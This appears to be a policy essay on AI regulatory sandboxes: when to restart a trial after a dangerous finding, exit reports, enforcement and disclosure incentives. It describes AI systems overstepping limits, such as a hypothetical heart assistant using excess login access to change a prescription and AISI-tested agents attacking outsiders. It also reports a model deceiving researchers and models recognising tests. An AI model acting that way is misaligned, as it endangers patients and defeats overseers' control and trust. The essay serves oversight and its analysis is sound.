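> The sandbox authority gives this assurance to the company on [date], relying on four facts that the company has confirmed in writing, with an explanation of how it checked each one: (a) the assistant uses version [number] of the model; (b) its login opens only the appointments calendar; (c) at most 200 adult patients, all at one hospital, use it; and (d) the company knows of no case in which the assistant acted, or tried to act, outside its permitted uses. While these facts are true, the authority does not intend to take enforcement action under [named rule] over the testing described in the sandbox plan. The assurance ends automatically on [end date], or earlier if any of these facts changes or proves to have been wrong,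 or if the assistant shows a dangerous capability, even if nobody foresaw it and nobody has been harmed. The company must then stop the testing covered by the assurance, move patients to the replacement care named in the sandbox plan, and tell the authority within 24 hours. The authority will answer any request for a new assurance within ten working days, and testing may not restart until it has answered. As far as the law allows, the authority will not penalise the company for relying on this assurance in good faith before it knew, or should have known, that the assurance had ended. The assurance does not bind other regulators or the courts, affect patients' rights, or approve or endorse the product. The company may show it to others only in full and, if it ends, must within two working days tell everyone who was shown it.

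## Repairing, restarting or ending the trial

By the end of the two-week pause, the heart assistant's engineers think they know what went wrong. When the patient asked for more tablets, the assistant tried to book her an appointment, but the calendar was full. The booking tool's error message listed everything else its login could open, and the assistant picked the prescription system. In the copy of the hospital's systems, the assistant tries to change the prescription in 14 of 100 replays when the engineers fill the calendar, and in one when they leave a single slot free.

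The start-up has given the tool a new login that opens only the calendar, shortened the error message, and told the assistant to pass questions about doses to a nurse. It wants to restart the trial on Monday.

The EU AI Act gives little guidance on this decision. Article 57 lets an authority suspend a trial temporarily but sets no test for lifting the suspension. Article 60 requires a company to suspend a real-world test after a serious incident until mitigation is in place, but doesn't specify who checks that the mitigation works. The authority and the company need their own standard, preferably written into the sandbox plan before either of them favours a particular outcome.

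### What to show before a restart

| Condition | Good enough for the heart assistant | Not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can explain the cause | The engineers can make the failure appear and disappear by filling and emptying the calendar | "A configuration error" |
| Somebody other than its author has tested the repair | An outside security tester spends a week trying to get past the new login | The engineer who wrote the repair reports that it works |
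| The original failure no longer occurs | No attempt in 300 replays, including variations on the conversation | One clean replay |
| Both sides have agreed a new monitoring plan | Any attempt to use the login elsewhere alerts the pharmacist at once, and staff have rehearsed switching the assistant off | More frequent meetings |

A good explanation predicts when the failure will happen and when it won't. The full calendar does this, but the login's excessive access doesn't, because the login had the same access during the five good weeks.

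An outside tester should check the repair, because its author will mostly look for the problems he had in mind when he wrote it. The authority should choose the tester, because one chosen by the start-up would depend on it for the next job. The AI Act makes sandboxes free for start-ups and other small companies except for "exceptional costs", and a test after a dangerous finding might count as one, so the plan should specify at the start who pays for it.

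Under the old monitoring arrangement, a pharmacist noticed the doubled dose only by chance. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 for organisations that test AI agents' cyber abilities, recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived logins that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. By that standard, the new login is the start-up's main repair, and the instruction about doses is a useful extra.

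Even if the start-up meets all four conditions, a pharmacist should approve every reply for another five weeks before the assistant answers patients alone again, because the repair resets the count of clean answers.

### Why passing the same test again proves little

Suppose the engineers replay the patient's conversation 20 times after the repair, and the assistant never tries to change the prescription. If the true failure rate were still 14%, this would happen about 5% of the time. So 20 clean replays are decent evidence of improvement, but they are compatible with a remaining failure rate of up to 14%. After 300 clean replays, that upper limit falls to 1%.

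If the engineers run the replays only with the new login, the assistant can't change a prescription whatever it tries. They will count zero changed prescriptions however many replays they run, even if the assistant is as ready to change them as before. They need to run one set of tests with the new login, to see whether it blocks changes to prescriptions, and another in the copy with the old login restored, to see whether the assistant still tries to make them. If it does, the authority might still allow a restart, but it would know that the new login is the only thing protecting patients.

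The engineers should also count partial failures. In the simulated security challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but it sometimes developed and tested an attack on one. A test that recorded only deliveries would have given it a perfect score. In the heart assistant's case, the engineers should record even a lookup of the prescription system's address.

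A repair can also fit the test too closely. If the start-up keeps adjusting the assistant until it passes the replayed conversation, it may have fixed only that conversation. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the underlying issue, so developers need evidence that the improvement "holds beyond those tests". The statistical reason, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), is that a test result supports predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it isn't clear how far it applies elsewhere.

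The outside tester should therefore write new cases and keep them from the engineers. For example, a patient might ask for fewer tablets or want a test result changed, or the obstacle might be a broken phone line instead of a full calendar. If the system fails these cases and the start-up repairs it again, the tester needs to write new ones.

Installing a newer model isn't a repair either. In the same simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted deliveries in 32% of runs, far more often than OpenAI's two earlier models, though that figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did better, but perhaps only because they recognised the test. A hospital can partly avoid this problem by using real patients' questions and showing the replies only to a pharmacist, since the assistant then has few clues that it is being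 watched.

Finally, if the trial will run 50 copies of the assistant at once, some of the retesting should too. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that researchers can't always predict what a group of agents will do by testing each one alone. In AISI's July incident, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, which no test of a single agent would have revealed.

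### How AISI restarted its tests

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing that week, about nine weeks after the incident.

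- Agents no longer get open internet access by default.
- New monitoring watches each evaluation as it runs. In August, UK AISI had said that this monitoring would be able to flag or block actions outside the test's scope.
- Test designers have to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because some of the July agents had been told, in effect, that they couldn't.

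AISI described this as the first phase of the work, and "most" means that some tests stayed paused. This is a sensible way to restart, because an organisation can resume its safer work first and check whether the new controls work before relying on them for more dangerous work.

The restart looks early when measured against the four conditions. AISI had listed the contributing factors in August, but it didn't publish its study of why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders until 23 October, three weeks after the restart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the security work, but that doesn't mean it checked the repair. METR's independent review was still to come. The original failure could certainly still occur, since Mythos 5 kept attempting attacks in AISI's simulations.

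I think the restart was still defensible, because AISI wasn't relying on the models to behave.

An agent on a network with no outside connection can attack anything there without hurting anyone. An organisation that can close every route to outsiders therefore has less need to understand why a model would take one. This argument is weaker when AISI decides that a test needs the internet, and it doesn't work for the heart assistant's replies, because the patients are inside the test environment. The new login protects their prescriptions, but it doesn't protect patients who follow bad advice.

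By 1 December, AISI was again publishing results from models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a simulated company network with no planted way in. A restart plan should allow for set-up errors, because even after a thorough overhaul some new tests will probably have them, as some of the July runs did.

Several AISI teams worked on the changes. AISI has warned about the cost of such protections for smaller evaluators, and a start-up with eight employees couldn't match them. A sandbox authority could build one secure copy of a hospital's systems and lend it to each health company in turn. This would cost less than each company building its own, and the authority would know how the copy worked.

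### A second signature

AISI decided for itself when to resume, but US rules for medical device trials don't leave that decision to the sponsor. Under 21 CFR 812.46(c), a sponsor that has terminated a trial of a significant-risk device can't resume it without approval from both the FDA and the ethics committee that oversees the trial. Significant-risk devices include implants, life-support equipment and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, if they could seriously endanger patients. For other devices, the ethics committee's approval alone is often enough.

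An AI sandbox could copy this rule for findings of the highest grade. The company would propose the restart, and both the authority and an independent committee would have to agree.

The US rule applies to "terminated" trials, so a sponsor that calls its stop a pause may be able to resume without approval. A sandbox plan should avoid this loophole by requiring approval to resume after any stop caused by a dangerous capability, whatever the company calls it. The plan should also set a deadline for the decision, perhaps ten working days, because a start-up can go bankrupt while it waits.

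### What OpenAI released and what it cancelled

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped work on one model and later released it, then cancelled another.

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused development of Astra. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The released model still had this ability, but OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use.

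On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal testing had shown that it didn't meet safety standards (Digital Journal, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model hadn't followed instructions in testing, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

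The two outcomes are consistent because a company can put filters and monitoring around a dangerous ability. That is much harder with a model that misreports its own actions, since the company relies partly on those reports to judge whether the protections work. A sandbox authority could make the same distinction. If the heart assistant had doubled the dose and then told the pharmacist that a doctor had ordered it, the authority should require far more evidence before a restart, and might reasonably end the trial.

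OpenAI's concerns included whether the model stayed "in scope and authorisation". Barez noted that the company hadn't publicly explained what this meant, and argued that such decisions shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Both are right, but carmakers have to meet published braking standards, while OpenAI set its own threshold and could set a different one for its next model. A company can also withdraw a promise to stop. According to Axios, Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them.

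A sandbox plan can prevent this by fixing the restart conditions in writing and requiring both sides to agree any change.

### Ending the trial

Some trials shouldn't restart, because the outside tester may get past every repair or the start-up may run out of money. The plan should limit the number of repair attempts. For example, the trial would end after two failed attempts unless the independent committee recommended a third attempt.

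The company then has to recall the system by revoking every login, deleting the hospital's copy and replacing the app on patients' phones with a message that gives the nurse's number. Staff also have to check anything the assistant arranged that hasn't happened yet, such as an appointment it booked for March. In Utah's pilot, a prescription renewed on the last day could run for another 90 days.

Test subjects may still need a product's benefits after its trial ends. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, sponsors must arrange before a trial for participants to get a beneficial treatment afterwards if they still need it. In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013. MIT Technology Review reported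 in 2023 that Leggett and her husband tried to buy the device, but she had to have it removed. Nothing was wrong with the implant, but the trial had no plan for a patient who had come to depend on it.

Losing the heart assistant is less serious, but some patients will have relied on its reminders for two months. An ordinary text message service can send the reminders instead, and the sandbox plan's 30 days of calls from a nurse give the hospital time to set one up.

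Patients who have paid for a product should get a refund, and those it has harmed may be owed much more. When the FCA designed its sandbox in 2015, it considered requiring firms to compensate customers for any losses, including investment losses, and to show beforehand that they had the money. That requirement would keep many start-ups out. Insurance is cheaper, and so is a small deposit that the company makes before the trial and gets back at the end. Either would still be available if the company went bankrupt.

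Under the AI Act's data rules, evidence about a dangerous capability may disappear just as investigators and injured patients begin to need it. The Act lets some sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but they must delete it when their participation ends, and they generally have to keep the logs of that processing only until then. People who withdraw from a real-world test can also ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their data. EU device law, by contrast, requires sponsors to keep a clinical investigation's documents for at least ten years after it ends.

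The authority can reduce the conflict by keeping the company formally in the sandbox, with testing suspended, until the investigation ends. It should also get legal advice on which records it may keep, since data protection law allows exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The hospital has to keep its own medical records anyway, and those will show the doubled dose.

### The final record and the company's veto

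Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authority must give the company an exit report on the activities, their results and what the two sides learned. If the company asks, the authority must also provide written proof of the activities "successfully carried out" in the sandbox.

The written proof is easy to misuse. The heart assistant's maker could ask for proof of the five good weeks and show investors a truthful official document that omits the sixth. The authority should state on every written proof that an exit report exists and that the two should be read together.

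Article 57 doesn't expressly require the exit report to mention incidents. A doubled dose is obviously a result of the trial, so an official would struggle to justify omitting it. But a vague line such as "the trial identified improvements to access management" might technically be enough. The sandbox plan should require the report to list every highest-grade finding, along with what the system did, what the company changed and who tested the change. US device rules give the sponsor of a significant-risk trial six months after it ends to submit a final report, and an AI sandbox could set a similar deadline.

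The exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree. The Commission's December 2025 draft of the common rules also gave the company this veto. The veto is in the Act itself, so the final regulation of November 2026 couldn't have removed it. Even the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board need the company's agreement to read the report.

There is a reasonable case for the veto. Sandboxes are voluntary, and a company that fears publicity can test elsewhere, leaving no exit report at all. Officials can also include more detail in a confidential report, such as the exact conversation and the name of the software supplier, which the next official to supervise a medical assistant will want. And publication can punish the start-up for finding and reporting a danger under supervision, while sparing a rival that never looked for one.

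The case against the veto rests partly on evidence from drug trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials known to the FDA with the versions in medical journals. Of the 38 trials the FDA considered positive, 37 were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

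Companies that can veto exit reports have the same incentive, and prospective buyers of a medical assistant would see a similarly flattering selection of reports. The patients also accepted a risk so that others could learn something, so the company shouldn't be able to withhold the most important finding.

The veto makes sense for source code, business plans and the company's name, at least for a while. It is much harder to defend when it hides the fact that a type of product turned out to be dangerous. Authorities can already publish some of this without the company's consent, because their annual sandbox reports must cover incidents. They could write that an AI system with a booking login changed a prescription after finding the calendar full. In a sandbox with a dozen projects, many readers would guess which company it was. The start-up would dislike that, but 30 other hospitals may have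 bought the same booking software, and they need to check their logins.

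## Whether taking part in a sandbox weakens later enforcement

Suppose the heart assistant passes its new tests, leaves the sandbox and goes on sale. Eighteen months later, at a hospital in another EU country, it finds the calendar full, uses a login that nobody has restricted and doubles a patient's dose. No pharmacist notices, and the patient dies. The start-up had seen this behaviour in week six of its trial, and so had a regulator. Officials who investigate the death might expect an easy case, but the trial could get in their way:

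- The law may forbid them to fine the company for what happened in the sandbox.
- They may be unable to obtain the trial's records, or to use them.
- The authority that chose the company and advised it may not want to punish it.
- Hospitals may have checked the product less carefully because a regulator had worked with it.

Only the ban on fines appears in the AI Act, and it is narrower than a company might hope.

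### What the ban on fines covers

Under Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act, authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The participant remains liable for damage to third parties. If the patient in week six had taken the double dose, she could have sued the start-up even if the authority couldn't have fined it.

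The ban on fines shouldn't protect the start-up from a fine over the later death. Article 57(12) sets no end date, but its conditions all concern conduct during the trial, and a company that has left the sandbox no longer has a plan to follow. The preamble to the final sandbox rules, which Europalov reproduces, also states that leaving a sandbox gives a product no presumption of conformity, so nobody has to assume it meets the Act's requirements.

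Even during the trial, the ban covers only fines. The authority can still suspend the testing or order corrections, and national criminal law still applies.

The wording may also leave out some participants. The sentence on damage mentions "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective ones. A provider is roughly a company that already supplies an AI system under its own name. If the start-up were testing a new version of a product already on sale, a strict official could argue that it had no protection from fines. This is probably a drafting slip, since a company can be the provider of an old version and the prospective provider of a new one, but such a participant should ask for a written answer before the trial begins.

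The ban on fines covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for the law in question actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on how to comply. If an official from the data protection authority attended every meeting but never mentioned logins, the start-up could still face a fine under the GDPR. The rule also gives the official a reason to keep quiet, because giving guidance could prevent the data protection authority from imposing a fine.

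### A company that carries on after the danger appears

Whether the start-up keeps its protection depends on what it does after the doubled dose.

| What the start-up does | Is it still safe from fines under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Reports the event, and keeps testing with a pharmacist approving each reply, as the authority advises | Yes |
| Keeps testing after crossing a stopping condition in the plan | No, because it has broken the plan |
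| Keeps testing after the authority has told it to stop | No |
| Says nothing and keeps testing, under a plan that doesn't cover the event | Unclear |

In the unclear case, the start-up can argue that it literally kept to its plan and followed all the guidance it received, since none of that guidance mentioned prescriptions. On this reading, it can retain its protection by saying nothing.

The authority can answer that its guidance assumed an assistant that only booked appointments. Once the start-up knew otherwise, it could hardly follow that guidance in good faith. The EU's Court of Justice has also long held that nobody may rely on EU law for abusive ends. The authority would probably win, but it shouldn't have to argue the point. If the plan requires a report within 24 hours, a start-up that stays silent breaches the plan and loses its protection.

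Article 57(12) doesn't specify how much protection a breach removes. If a single breach exposed a company to fines for the whole trial, a company that had already hidden a danger for a week would have a strong incentive to keep hiding it. A better rule would remove protection only from the moment of the breach, and restore some of it if the company comes forward.

### How sandbox records reach enforcement officials

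A company that did well in a sandbox can show the market surveillance authority its exit report and written proof. Article 57(7) requires that authority, and the bodies that certify products, to take both documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. No matching rule requires anyone to send them a bad report.

In some countries the market surveillance authority will already have the information from the sandbox, because the Act allows it to run the sandbox itself. Where a separate body runs the sandbox, that body can pass on what it knows. Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets but doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information and warnings.

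The invented case is harder because the death happens in another country, where the authority may never have heard of the trial. If the start-up has vetoed publication of the exit report, officials there can't look it up. Yet the preamble to the final rules calls for mutual recognition of sandbox results across the EU. Those officials could therefore give the product credit for a successful trial without learning what happened in week six.

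Once authorities have the records, they can probably use them. Article 57 doesn't ban the use of sandbox evidence, and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems, lets authorities use any document, finding or statement as evidence in an investigation. But companies have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company hand over documents but couldn't force it to give answers that admitted an infringement. The assistant's logs are plainly documents, but an official would have a weaker legal basis for demanding that the founder explain why she kept testing.

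A sandbox might still promise not to use certain evidence, so that companies speak freely. Under its rules, the US aviation regulator can't use pilots' near-miss reports to NASA, or information derived from them, in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

A promise not to use a company's disclosures against it can ruin a later case. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under a guarantee that prosecutors wouldn't use his words against him. The prosecutors sealed their own evidence beforehand to prove that they had found it independently, but an appeals court still set aside his convictions in 1990 because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on the televised testimony. If a sandbox authority promised not to use anything "derived from" a company's report, the testimony of any engineer who had read the report could be challenged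 in the same way.

It would be safer for the authority to promise only that it will not use a promptly filed report, or the explanation in it, as grounds for a fine. It could still use the logs for any purpose, and it could use all the information it had, including the report, to suspend a trial, warn hospitals or recall a product.

### Punishing a project the authority supervised

A public case against the start-up would also put the sandbox officials' own work before a court, including their failure to notice the login. The officials might choose a warning instead and sincerely believe it was proportionate.

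If one body both runs the sandbox and enforces the rules, its enforcement team has easy access to the trial records, but colleagues who run the sandbox would prefer that the team not open them. Giving enforcement to a separate body removes this conflict of interest, but someone then has to transfer the records to that body.

A country could keep the sandbox and enforcement in one body but automatically send every finding of the highest grade to the enforcement team. Somebody outside the sandbox team would decide whether to open a case. The sandbox officials would have to disclose what guidance they had given the start-up, because it shouldn't be penalised for following a regulator's bad advice.

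### What American and British schemes offer

Texas promises sandbox participants more protection from enforcement than the EU does. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, the state can admit a company to its AI sandbox for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause. During that time, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for violating a law that the programme has waived. The state can't waive the Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI systems that intentionally encourage suicide.

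In the EU, a company's protection depends on its good conduct, whereas in Texas it depends on which laws the state has waived. A company in Texas that discovers a danger and keeps testing therefore seems to stay protected until the state removes it from the programme. An agency can recommend removal if the system poses an undue risk to public safety. But participants report quarterly, so a danger that appears the day after a report could go unreported for three months, and the agency might not know during that time that it has grounds to recommend removal.

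Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company. An agreement can waive a rule (as Doctronic's does), lower civil fines, give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty, or set out when users get compensation. All other law continues to apply. Negotiating separately lets the state fit the protection to the product, and a good negotiator could make the protection end as soon as a dangerous capability appears.

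Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a US federal bill, in September 2025. The law firm Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* describes it as, in effect, a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that companies could obtain waivers of federal rules for up to two years, renewable to a maximum of ten. They would have to describe foreseeable risks and their plans to reduce them, disclose publicly that they were in a sandbox, and notify regulators within 72 hours if harm occurred. The 72-hour requirement would probably not apply to the cancelled double dose.

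A February 2026 copy of *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Britain has two schemes with nearly the same name. The government launched one of them, the advisory AI Growth Lab, for legal services in June 2026. It changes no legal requirements, according to the government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). The government's application notice, *AI Growth Lab*, rules out any "safe harbour or letters of comfort". A law firm that tests a chatbot there has no more protection from enforcement than one that tests it alone.

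The other scheme is still a proposal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) asked for evidence on a sandbox that would modify rules for AI products across the economy. The sandbox needs new powers to set aside legislation temporarily, which HM Treasury promises in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) to have ready in 2027 through the Regulating for Growth Bill. Luke Scanlon, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the plan but wanted more clarity about liability "if something goes wrong".

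| Scheme | If a company keeps testing after a danger appears | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | It loses protection if it breaks the plan or ignores guidance | In force, but few sandboxes are open |
| Texas | It seems to keep its protection until the state removes it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Utah | It depends on the agreement | Operating |
| Federal SANDBOX Act | It would have to report harm within 72 hours | Not enacted |
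| UK advisory AI Growth Lab | It has no protection to lose | Launched for legal services |
| UK AI Growth Lab with power to set aside laws | The government could pause or stop the test | Waiting for legislation |

Unusually, the British proposal lets ministers ask Parliament to make the relaxed rules permanent for everyone if a test shows that a product is safe and effective under them. This is a sensible way to learn which rules are unnecessary, but it also means a company that reports a danger may prevent a change that its whole industry wants and that ministers may have announced.

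### Trust borrowed from the regulator

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide to those proposed powers, tells companies that taking part could help them "build credibility with investors, customers and partners". The government also warns that taking part in the advisory lab is not an endorsement. Investors who meet a company from either scheme may not understand the difference.

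Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska call this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (2022) argues that a sandbox can make risky financial products look safer because the state has been involved with them. Payactiv's dispute with the CFPB over supposed endorsement suggests that this concern is realistic. This weakens enforcement because a hospital that trusts a product looks less hard for faults and so reports fewer. If the regulator later brings a case, the company can also reply that the regulator worked with it for six months and seemed content.

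Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, warned in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that a scheme meant to encourage innovation may lead regulators to give too little weight to protecting consumers and the financial system. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* objects more broadly that Cruz's bill would create an unprecedented means of federal deregulation. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that the bill would grant a waiver automatically if an agency failed to act within 90 days. The White House science office could also overrule an agency that refused.

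Cruz replied that a sandbox is "not a free pass". The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, which supports the bill, presents sandboxes as a way to encourage new policies where existing rules or bureaucracy hold back AI. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* notes that insurers already use sandboxes to test new ways of assessing customers under relaxed rules.

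A better argument for sandboxes is that a regulator can't enforce rules against behaviour it never hears about. Without a sandbox, the start-up might have tested its assistant on 200 patients with no official watching. What officials learn in a sandbox also helps them supervise companies outside it. In December 2025, Spain's authority published guidelines on complying with the AI Act that drew on its sandbox, Marcelin reports.

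That argument works well for a sandbox that keeps the law in force, or one that waives a rule after someone has examined the product. It is much weaker when a waiver takes effect because an agency did not respond. The company could then truthfully tell customers that it was testing with federal permission, even though no official had looked at the test.

### What the studies measure

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, is the best-known study of sandboxes. Firms joined the FCA's sandbox in successive groups, so the researchers could compare those that had entered with similar firms that hadn't. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

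This is far below the 6.6-fold difference that supporters quote. The two figures measure slightly different things, but much of the gap probably comes from selection, since the FCA picks promising firms, which attract money anyway.

Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo (2020) linked the adoption of sandboxes to growth in venture investment in financial technology. The FCA reported in its own 2017 review that about 90% of firms in its first group moved towards a wider launch after testing.

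None of these studies measures whether sandbox products hurt fewer people or whether the firms later broke the law less often. Cornelli and colleagues think that entering a sandbox attracts money partly because it gives investors information about the firm. That information is useful if sandbox firms really are safer, but otherwise the regulator has lent its reputation to ordinary risks. The funding figures would look the same in either case, so they can't settle the dispute about riskwashing.

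To study later violations, researchers could compare accepted companies with those that narrowly missed a place, but sandboxes as small as Spain's have too few of either. Suppose 10% of rejected companies break the rules within three years, and the sandbox halves that rate. Researchers would need about 435 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

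Researchers would also have trouble interpreting a count of penalties. Officials know sandbox companies well, so they may spot more violations, but they may record fewer if they are reluctant to punish those companies. A low count could mean that the products are safe or that nobody wanted to bring a case. Researchers would do better to have outsiders test products from sandbox companies and other companies in the same way, some years after launch.

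### When hiding a danger is cheaper

All the figures in this example are invented. A company discovers a danger that nobody else has seen. Telling the authority would pause the trial and cost the company €2 million. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the authority will find out and fine it €15 million. The expected fine is €1.5 million, so a company that cares only about money would expect to save €500,000 by hiding the danger.

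In general, such a company conceals when

*D* > *p* × *F*

where *D* is the cost of disclosure, *p* the chance of discovery and *F* the penalty. A company that gets caught will probably have to pause as well, which raises the expected cost of concealment to €1.7 million. It still conceals.

The table leaves out that second pause and changes the other figures.

| Change | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
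|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2m | €1.5m | Conceal |
| Disclosing also brings a 20% chance of the €15m fine | €5m | €1.5m | Conceal |
| Prompt disclosure brings no fine and a shorter pause costing €1m | €1m | €1.5m | Disclose |
| The fine for concealment rises to €25m | €2m | €2.5m | Disclose |
| The chance of discovery rises to 20% | €2m | €3m | Disclose |

The authority needs to promise not to fine companies that report promptly, because without that promise disclosure could cost a company €5 million. But the promise isn't enough here, since the starting figures are already based on no fine for disclosure. The authority also has to get the cost of the pause below €1.5 million, which it can do by deciding quickly and letting the harmless parts of the trial continue.

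The AI Act limits how far higher fines can encourage disclosure. With a 10% chance of discovery, a fine must exceed €20 million to make disclosure cheaper than concealment. Article 99 caps fines for breaking most of the duties on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the cap reaches €20 million only for companies with a turnover of about €670 million or more.

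For small companies, including start-ups, the limit is whichever figure is *lower*. A start-up with a turnover of €3 million faces a maximum of €90,000, so it would save money by concealing the danger to avoid a €2 million pause, even if it were certain to be caught. On a literal reading, a start-up that hasn't sold anything yet faces a maximum of zero. Data protection fines have no such limit for small companies, but they help only when the danger involves personal data. The AI Act gives small companies priority in sandboxes, so its fines will do little to deter many participants.

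The authority can more easily raise the chance of discovery. In the original example, it only has to exceed 13.3%. Comparing the company's logs with the hospital's would help, and so would protecting employees who report. If ten people know about the danger and each has a 1% chance of telling the authority, the chance that at least one of them will is about 10%. If 100 people know, as at Cruise, it is 63%. (This assumes that they decide independently, which colleagues seldom do.)

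Liability for damage also encourages disclosure. Suppose that hiding the danger also carries a 5% chance of an injury for which the company would have to pay €12 million. That adds €600,000 to the expected cost of concealment, bringing it to €2.1 million and making disclosure less expensive. Article 57(12) keeps companies liable to people they hurt, which gives them a reason to disclose that doesn't depend on the authority's willingness to fine them. The effect is weaker for a start-up that would go bankrupt before it paid.

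Competition authorities have used this logic for decades by waiving punishment for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller studied the stronger American version introduced in 1993. Cartel discoveries rose around the time of the change and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if more cartels confessed at first and fewer formed afterwards.

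Cartel members have a reason to confess quickly because another member might confess first. A sandbox participant doesn't face that pressure, so the plan has to set deadlines for reporting. It could offer full protection from fines for a report within 24 hours, half protection for a report within a week, and none once the authority has found the danger itself.
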